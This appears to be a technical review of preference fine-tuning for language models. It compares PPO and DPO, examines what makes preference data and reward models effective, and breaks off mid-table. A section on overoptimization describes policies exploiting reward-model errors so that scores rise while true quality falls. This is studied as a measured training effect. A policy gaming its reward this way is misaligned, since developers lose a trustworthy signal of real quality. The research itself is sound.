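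A standard remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a component's contribution over all possible orders. It gives 4.5 points to data and 4.2 to the algorithm in the coding example, and about 3.8 and 0.7 in the overall one. To avoid depending on a single order, Wever and colleagues apply it to all subsets of changes, whereas earlier ablation methods changed one setting after another along a single path. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) explains that such a path accounts for the difference between two particular configurations, and that importance near one configuration can differ from importance across the whole range.

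No one can average the effects of the four components in Ivison and colleagues' study over every possible order of changes, because DPO has no reward model to enlarge and no policy training prompts to replace. Those two changes have to come after the switch to PPO, and their effects of 0.6 and −0.4 apply only to a developer who has already chosen PPO and UltraFeedback. The bottom two places in the ranking therefore rest on less evidence than the top two, which are based on ten comparable models.

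### The check on Llama 3

The results above all come from one base model from 2023. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They fine-tuned it on the TÜLU 2 demonstrations, then ran DPO and PPO with the same settings as before. The SFT model scored 61.3, DPO on UltraFeedback 64.1, and PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9.

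Ivison and colleagues reverse this result in the text of their paper. They list "DPO performing better than PPO" among the trends that carried over, but their table has PPO ahead by 0.8 points. The sentence is unchanged in the NeurIPS version. It is almost certainly a slip, since PPO was also ahead in the earlier experiments, whose trends they describe as similar.

PPO's overall lead over DPO is of similar size on both base models, but it comes from different categories. On Llama 2 with UltraFeedback, PPO led in five of the six categories, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On Llama 3, its lead came entirely from instruction following, where PPO scored 56.0 and DPO 50.4. Across the other five categories combined, PPO was slightly behind. Its lead in coding shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3, and in truthfulness it went from 2.2 points ahead to 1.8 behind. The Llama 3 check therefore supports a small overall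 advantage for PPO, again from single runs, but not the claim that PPO is especially good for coding.

Adding math and code prompts may also do more harm on some base models than on others. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO on Llama 3 scored 65.8 with UltraFeedback's prompts and 58.9 with the mixture that included extra math and code, which is lower than the SFT model's score. Reasoning, one of the skills the extra prompts were supposed to improve, fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The overall drop was 6.9 points, compared with 0.4 on the other base model, but one run can't show whether the prompts caused it or the training went wrong for another reason.

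## What makes preference data effective?

Ivison and colleagues attribute the large differences between preference datasets to data quality, but one dataset can be better than another in at least five ways. Its labels can be more accurate, its chosen responses can be of higher quality, the two responses in a pair can differ more clearly, its prompts can cover more kinds of task, and it can be larger. Existing datasets differ in all five ways at once, so to separate the effects, researchers have to start from one pool of prompts and responses and change as little as possible.

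### Scoring each aspect separately

The two versions of UltraFeedback come close to such an experiment on labels, since they rank the same responses in different ways. Training on the fine-grained version, which averages GPT-4's scores for separate qualities, gave an overall score of 61.0, against 60.3 for the version with a single score. The lead was 2.1 points in reasoning and 1.7 each in truthfulness and instruction following. An overall difference of 0.7 between single runs is weak evidence. UltraFeedback also has four responses to each prompt, and a new ranking can change which two form the pair, so the difference isn't purely an effect of labels.

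Ivison and colleagues also point to HelpSteer, whose annotators scored several qualities separately. Models trained on its 9,270 pairs performed about as well as models trained on HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many. The scoring method may not be the reason, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and response writers.

Separate scores do have one clear use, which is to reveal disagreement that a single score hides. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found explicit conflicts between preferences in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback's samples. A response may be the more helpful of the two, for example, and also the less truthful. To find such cases, they train a small reward model for each aspect. For a pair $z$ labelled on aspect $k$, they add up the reward gaps that the models for the other aspects predict,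 and reverse the sign:

$$\mathrm{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\Delta\tilde r_{k'}(z)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the preference divergence. Each gap $\Delta\tilde r$ lies between −1 and 1. If a pair's label is for helpfulness and the other two models predict gaps of +0.8 and +0.6 in favor of the same response, the divergence is −1.4 and the pair is a good candidate to keep. If they predict −0.5 and +0.1, the divergence is +0.4 and the pair is a candidate for removal. Running ordinary DPO on the 30% of pairs with the most negative values worked better than training on all the data. But a response that wins on every aspect probably also wins by a wider margin, so the method selects for contrast as well as for reliable labels.

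### Strong and weak response writers

To find out why UltraFeedback did so well, Ivison and colleagues trained on parts of it. They sorted the 17 models that wrote its responses into strong, middle and weak groups by average score. For each group, they kept only its models' responses to 10,000 prompts. They used the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one. In separate runs, they kept responses from all 17 models but used prompts from only one of UltraFeedback's sources.

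| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No preference training* | – | *56.6* | *44.2* | *56.8* |
| Strong writers | 10,000 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle writers | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak writers | 10,000 | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| TruthfulQA prompts | 811 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| FalseQA prompts | 2,339 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
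| UltraChat prompts | 9,929 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Evol Instruct prompts | 10,000 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT prompts | 19,948 | 60.2 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| Flan V2 prompts | 20,939 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The strong group included GPT-4 and the weak group included models as poor as Pythia 12B, yet their results differ by only 0.8 points. GPT-4 labelled all three subsets, so the experiment tested only the models that wrote the responses. That is not enough to support the view Ivison and colleagues base on it, that good labels matter more than strong writers. In their one comparison of labelling methods, per-aspect and overall scores led to results 0.7 points apart, about as small a difference as the writers made.

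Dataset size had a larger effect. The full dataset scored 2.4 points above the best subset of about 10,000 pairs and 3.7 above the worst. Every run made the same number of passes over its data, so training on the full dataset also took about six times as many steps.

The evidence on prompts is harder to interpret. Five of the six prompt sources that Ivison and colleagues compared were each best in at least one category, with ShareGPT best for instruction following and Flan V2 for truthfulness. The sixth source, 811 TruthfulQA prompts, led in no category and slightly lowered the truthfulness score. Ivison and colleagues write that all six led in at least one category, which is not quite right, and take this as a reason to mix sources. But at around 10,000 pairs, UltraChat prompts alone did better than any of the three subsets sorted by which models wrote the responses. The UltraChat pairs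 could combine any two of the 17 models, so their responses may have differed more in quality.

### The case for good chosen responses

Two studies from 2025 varied the responses more carefully, but at first seem to contradict each other. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters much more than that of the rejected ones.

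Their theory starts from the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Consider the pairs that contain responses $a$ and $b$. The share in which $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

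This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit reward equals this quantity, up to a constant, which gives the policy

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best DPO can do is match $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit how good the model can get. They also note that two sets of rejected responses may lead to similar policies if they differ only where chosen responses are rare.

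Coverage may also matter, because by their analysis DPO never raises the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove much the same result (the two papers share two co-authors) and add that frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal. Both proofs treat responses as if they could change separately, which isn't possible in a real network. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of a response that was similar in meaning to the chosen one but was not in the data.

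To test the theory, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on different combinations of chosen and rejected responses. Below, the chosen responses' scores and the gaps between chosen and rejected responses are in the reward model's units, where a higher score is better. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length. The last column is an average, calculated for this report, of their results on GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

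| Chosen / rejected | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No preference training* | – | – | *12.7* | *65.0* |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
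| Low / worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

The AlpacaEval 2 results match Pan and colleagues' description. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while replacing the rejected response changed the score by at most 2.9. On the other four benchmarks, however, "high over worst" beat "best over high", even though its chosen responses were clearly poorer. The gap between its chosen and rejected responses was more than twice as wide.

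A second experiment isolates the effect of the gap better because it widens the gap by changing only the rejected responses. Widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points, and in another comparison, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score by 0.8. When the gap stayed about the same and the chosen responses improved by two to three units, the score rose by 8.7 and 7.1. Per unit of reward, that is roughly 2 to 4 points for better chosen responses and less than 1 for a wider gap. MMLU and IFEval scores also changed more here when the chosen responses improved than when the gap widened. These results, averaged over three runs per setting, are the strongest evidence for Pan and colleagues' position.

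They also examined a special case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained keeps producing the rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, all pairs have almost the same weight. Pushing down random samples from the model then has no effect on average, because it pushes down all responses in proportion, so training is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In the experiment, fine-tuning scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 37.6.

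### The case for contrast

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from two responses that are both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. They call this difference in quality the "delta".

The simplest experiment in "The Delta Learning Hypothesis" uses the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response before the experiment's training. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred a response with three headings to one with two raised it to 81.1, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it stayed close to 5.9.

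The large-scale test also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Tülu 3's original preference data used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge.

| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
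|---|---|---|
| *No preference training* | *12.2* | *57.2* |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | 32.8 | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in Tülu 3's data at 4.44 out of 5 and those from Qwen 3B at 3.98, but models trained on the two datasets performed equally well. Qwen 1.5B scored 11.4 points below the model being trained, yet training on its responses could still improve that model.

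Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every possible pairing of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected responses, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on the five-point scale. Better chosen responses helped until they roughly matched the level of the model being trained, and helped little beyond that. Two datasets left the model worse than it was without preference training. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's responses as chosen and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model's as rejected. During training on these datasets, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid answers better than its own.

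In the same work, always preferring the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's choice on only 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o changed the average score from 63.4 to 62.9, so the disagreements did no visible harm. It apparently matters more that labels are right on average than that every label is right.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between a classifier's weights and the correct ones, so that 1 means perfect. A student with skill $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with skill $\alpha_c$ over those of a worse teacher with skill $\alpha_r$. Their condition for improvement is

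$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\,(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. With teachers at 0.3 and 0.1 and a student at 0.6, the left side is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. In many dimensions, $N$ is usually close to zero because unrelated errors rarely point the same way, and so the student improves although both teachers are worse. The errors of language models may be less unrelated than this, since the models learn from much of the same text.

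### Do these findings conflict?

Pan et al. and Geng et al. mostly agree about the rejected responses. Pan et al. accept that DPO can't learn from two responses that are too similar, and Geng et al. find that widening the gap between them stops helping beyond a certain point. Pan et al. may have worked mainly with gaps above that point, but this can't be checked because their reward scale can't be converted to the five-point scale.

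Pan and colleagues disagree with Geng about whether the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on the trained policy, and their formula supports Geng's view. Suppose a prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, and the reference model is correct 50% of the time, the chosen responses 20% and the rejected ones 10%. The correct answer is twice as common among chosen as among rejected responses, and the wrong one is 0.89 times as common. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a trained policy that is correct 69% of the time, well above the chosen responses' 20%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy is almost always correct. The ceiling appears only in special cases, such as when the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1.

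Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. In Pan and colleagues' first experiment, the quality of the chosen responses matters most on AlpacaEval 2. In Geng and colleagues' results, AlpacaEval 2 is also the benchmark most sensitive to which model wrote the responses. Its score rose by 20.3 points when Qwen 3B wrote the chosen responses instead of Qwen 1.5B, which accounts for almost half of the improvement in the 11-benchmark average.

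It is still unclear whether chosen responses well above the model's own level bring any further benefit. Geng and colleagues saw hardly any. In Pan and colleagues' data, going from high-quality to best-quality chosen responses still added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but they don't report how the starting model's own responses would have scored.

Ivison and colleagues' strong subset fits both accounts only loosely. It had the best chosen responses, but its rejected responses also came from strong models. The average scores of the four models that wrote its responses ranged from 4.12 to 4.50, a spread of 0.38, while the weak group's spread was at least 0.87. Lower contrast could have cancelled the benefit of better responses, as it may have in Geng and colleagues' two failed datasets. But the middle group had a spread of only about 0.3 and scored highest. Ivison and colleagues don't report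 the score gaps within the actual pairs, and their results are single runs 0.8 points apart, so the three subsets neither confirm nor contradict the later studies.

### Auditing existing datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* examines five published datasets pair by pair, whereas the work described so far constructed its own pairs. A 70-billion-parameter model labelled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model scored both responses. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 data), the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of programming problems, where mistakes are easier to see. The reward model also makes errors, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean that the dataset's label is wrong.

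The audit also complicates the case for scoring aspects separately. The version of HelpSteer it covers, whose rankings also come from averaged scores, did worse than UltraFeedback on both main models. The two responses to each HelpSteer prompt often had nearly equal rewards, and the labelling model rated 35% of the prompts average or worse.

The paper then builds a new mixture from the five datasets in three steps. The first step kept pairs with a good prompt, a chosen response that the reward model scored above the rejected one, and a reward above a cutoff. That left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO. On a Llama 3.1 8B model, this barely improved the average over 14 benchmarks, from 53.96 to 54.16, and it lowered the scores for coding and instruction following. The second step added back 17,000 math and code pairs, which raised the average to 55.36. The third added 3,000 information-seeking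 and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality, which raised it to 56.04.

The final mixture, UltraMix, beat TuluDPO on all eight models in the study. Strict filtering had evidently removed kinds of tasks that the model needed, and adding a small number of pairs fixed this. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering and how much from combining five sources, since TuluDPO is only one of them.

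### Cleaning, and its dependence on the loss

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, mostly with Llama 3 8B and DPO. Some use a language model as judge, some use reward models, and others apply simple rules to the prompts or responses. The method with the highest average reward on all four datasets removes a pair when more than half of six public reward models score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The rewards were measured by a separate reward model that wasn't used in the cleaning.

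Swapping the two labels usually worked less well than removing the pair. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, the average reward was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after swapping. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had marked in another dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request with missing information, so neither order of the labels could make those pairs useful. Their procedure also fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses before preference training, so some of the benefit of removal may come from better demonstrations.

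Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven other preference losses. They compared the reward-model vote with a method that keeps only the 6,000 prompts a tagging model rates as most complex. The table shows the change in average reward relative to uncleaned data, which we averaged over the four datasets.

| Loss | Removal by vote | Complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.98 | +0.33 |
| IPO | +0.95 | +0.86 |
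| AOT | +0.84 | +0.21 |
| ORPO | +0.82 | +0.05 |
| SLiC | +0.73 | +0.44 |
| rDPO | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| KTO | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| CPO | −0.13 | +0.63 |

Removal by vote helped in 30 of the 32 combinations of loss and dataset. The larger exception was CPO on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell by 2.6. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs, gained nothing on average from either method. Yeh and Li suggest that losses designed to tolerate noise, such as KTO and rDPO, need less label cleaning and benefit more from informative prompts. The rDPO results don't support this well, as rDPO gained slightly more from the vote. A few extreme results also account for much of the average gains. Without UltraFeedback, ORPO's gain from the vote drops from 0.82 to 0.27.

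### Keeping three percent of the data

None of this shows how well a small selected set performs against a random set of the same size. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) includes that control. Mistral 7B wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, so the data also came from the model being trained. Three copies of a small language model scored each response from 1 to 10, each on a different quality (helpfulness, factuality or conciseness), and a fourth copy subtracted up to 0.15 for flaws. A response counted as desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and as undesirable if all three were at most 4. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses passed this filter.

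With KTO, training on the selected responses gave a score of 7.50 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o grades out of 10. A random sample of the same size (1,871) gave 7.10, below the model's 7.41 before this training. On IFEval, the selected responses gave 57.3 and the random sample 52.8. Over four runs of each, selection therefore made a real difference, but the difference can't be attributed to labels alone, because the filter also produced an extreme contrast. The desirable responses had an average score of 9.2 and the undesirable ones 2.4.

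Yao and colleagues attribute the data's effectiveness to agreement among the evaluators, and they also discard responses whose three scores have a variance of 2.5 or more. As stated, that rule should remove almost nothing, because the score thresholds already keep the three scores within about three points of one another. This limits the variance to about 2, or about 3 with the sample formula. Yet they report that dropping the rule more than doubles the dataset and lowers the MT-Bench score to 7.24. Replacing the evaluators with other models changed up to 29% of the selection but left the MT-Bench score between 7.45 and 7.46, so the exact choice of responses doesn't seem to matter much.

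The gains were less general than the main result suggests. The Mistral model's math score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness score penalized long derivations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure gave 7.80, slightly below the untuned model's 7.85. The benefit again depended on the loss, as the MT-Bench scores for Mistral show:

| Loss | UltraFeedback | Filtered responses |
|---|---|---|
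| KTO | 7.25 | 7.50 |
| DPO | 7.08 | 7.35 |
| SimPO | 7.23 | 7.38 |
| ORPO | 7.42 | 7.32 |

The UltraFeedback runs used 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 single responses for KTO. With the filtered set, KTO could use all 1,871 responses, but the other losses could use only 742 pairs because they need a desirable and an undesirable response to the same prompt. ORPO did worse with the filtered data, while KTO improved by 0.25, although it gained nothing on average from cleaning in Yeh and Li's benchmark. The benefit of a better dataset therefore depends partly on the training algorithm.

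## Why do better reward models bring such small gains?

Ivison and colleagues built three reward models that clearly beat their original one in direct tests, but only one improved the PPO-trained policy overall, and by just 0.6 points. This is surprising because PPO learns about preferences only through the reward model, so a better reward model ought to produce a better policy.

### Four reward models, one policy

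The original reward model had 13 billion parameters and learned from UltraFeedback's 60,908 preference pairs. To improve it, Ivison's team increased its size to 70 billion parameters, trained it on 259,851 pairs from six datasets, or did both. They tested all four reward models in two ways before using them for PPO. RewardBench, a widely used test, measures a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. In the best-of-16 test, the SFT model wrote 16 responses to each benchmark question, and each reward model picked one of the same 16 as the answer.

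| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8k after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 gains cover only benchmarks that require long answers. The published scores on those benchmarks actually average to gains of 10.0 and 8.5 for the two 70B models, which leaves the order unchanged.

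The 13B reward model trained on the mixture scored highest on RewardBench but produced the worst policy. The original came last in both direct tests but produced the second-best policy. The rank correlation with the overall score after PPO is −0.8 for RewardBench and +0.4 for best-of-16. Four single runs with scores within 1.2 points of one another can't establish a negative relationship, but they show no sign of a strong positive one.

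Most of the largest reward model's benefit was in math. Replacing the original reward model with the 70B UltraFeedback model raised the GSM8k score by 5 points. GSM8k counts for a twelfth of the overall score, so this accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6-point overall gain. Instruction following rose by 1.4 points, while coding and factuality fell slightly.

The best-of-16 results suggest that PPO missed much of the gain available from the reward models. When the two 70B reward models picked from 16 attempts, the GSM8k score rose from 46.0 to 67.0 and 67.5. After PPO with the same reward models, the policies scored 58.0 and 51.5. The comparison favors best-of-16, which gets 16 attempts at every test question, while the policies get one and were trained on general prompts. Still, the reward models could identify many correct answers that the trained policies did not give.

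Some reward model improvements also had little room to raise the policy's scores. On the safety part of RewardBench, the original reward model scored 52.2, close to random guessing, and the 13B mixture model scored 85.9. But the SFT model already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks, and PPO with the original reward model left that score unchanged. Scoring unsafe responses more accurately probably helps little when the policy rarely produces them.

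### Tests on other models' responses

The pairs in a benchmark usually come from many different models, whereas in PPO the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. A reward model that is more accurate than another on benchmark pairs can therefore be less accurate on the policy's responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models for the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy. One trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from other models but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's responses, correctly ranked 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively.

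In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores on a newer benchmark with their results in best-of-N sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. For PPO, they used 17 reward models to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before preference training and 60.3 after DPO.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
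|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, benchmark scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with best-of-16 results and −0.3 with PPO results. Their PPO scores span only 1.2 points, so the minus sign means little. Over all 17 runs, the correlation with PPO results is also about 0.7, but it falls to 0.2 without the worst reward model. Malik's team deliberately trained some of the poor reward models on reversed preferences. A benchmark can therefore look highly predictive because it detects terrible reward models, even if it doesn't help anyone choose between good ones.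 Each PPO score also comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, which would hide any late decline caused by a weaker reward model.

The Llama-based reward models are puzzling because they did best on the benchmark and at picking from 16 responses, yet the policies trained with them ended up at most 2.3 points above the model that PPO started from. An unfamiliar style of response can't be the whole reason, at least not at the start of training, because the 16 responses came from that same starting model. Malik and colleagues attribute the weak results to the reward model and the policy having different lineages, and they advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own base model. They also found that reward models slightly favor responses from the model they were built on, but they did not test whether this causes the weak results.

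Mismatched benchmarks can also mislead developers who use DPO. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine public reward models score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they ran DPO with the top-scoring response as chosen and a random lower-ranked one as rejected. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models and some without this DPO training.

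Training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's Arena score the most, from 1178 to 1216, enough to win about 55% of votes against the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same developer brought the score to 1209, a difference from the best result that is within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, left the policy at 1172, no better than before. The reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these Arena scores.

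This experiment used only the order of the reward model's scores, so the gaps between them could not affect the outcome. The benchmark evidently ranked the reward models by something other than what these voters cared about. Frick and colleagues built a replacement benchmark from human votes and checkable answers, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the final Arena scores. That figure is probably too high, because they compared many metrics and categories on only nine reward models. They also found that a reward model's weaker categories predicted its results better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot.

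*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this problem the "proxy gap" and reports that its tests of individual users' preferences track best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. But matching the test to the training setup doesn't close the gap by itself. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. Even when they measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts, its correlation with policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

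### Overoptimization

A reward model's accuracy also changes during training, because the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned to judge. The reward model scores some responses too highly, and optimization makes the policy produce more of them. At some point, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of this effect.

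Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of them. Gao's team then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the results:

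$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gain, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly errors erode it. For reinforcement learning, $a'$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, and larger reward models differed mainly in having a smaller $b'$.

A developer who stops optimizing early, or uses a strong KL penalty, will see little of the difference between a weaker and a stronger reward model. At $d=1$ the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives a gold score of $a'$ whatever the reward model's size. As an invented example, suppose $a'=1$, with $b'=0.5$ for the weaker reward model and 0.4 for the stronger one. At $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, the gold scores are 1.31 and 1.45. The gold score peaks at 1.36 with the weaker model and 1.79 with the stronger one, but the stronger model's peak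 comes at a KL divergence of 20. The formula is unreliable very close to the starting point, and Gao's team measured gold scores, not benchmark results, so the exact numbers shouldn't be carried over to other setups.

The same work helps explain why best-of-16 can look so good. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most

$$\log 16 - \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 1.84$$

and it searches close to that model's usual responses. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same increase in reward, so it can reach responses that the best-of-16 test never checks.

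Ivison and colleagues saw signs of overoptimization in their own runs. With the 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply when they weakened the KL penalty. Performance held up better under a weaker penalty with the 70B model, and they used a coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 for the larger reward models. When they trained for three passes over the prompts with the 70B model, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but IFEval peaked after half a pass and GSM8k after one. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so optimizing harder against the reward model helped on that benchmark and hurt on others. These gains and losses partly cancel out in an average over 11 benchmarks.

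DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes how win rates judged by GPT-4 change with distance in DPO and related methods.

Overoptimization limits how much a policy can gain from a flawed reward model, but it doesn't explain why a better one would fail to help. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more data both led to higher gold scores. The explanation must be that a reward model can be accurate and still guide the policy badly.

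### Accurate rewards that are too close together

Reward accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, also use the distances between them. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write get almost the same score, the policy has little reason to prefer any of them. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance for a prompt $x$:

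$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy. The same reward model can therefore have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

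Their main theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount $\gamma$. If $V_0$ is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\,V_0^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and the network. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. Razin's team show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't quickly recover. In other words, the policy starts on a plateau and takes a long time to leave it. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

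Suppose a policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model puts them in the right order and another swaps the best two:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Ordered correctly | Partly misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
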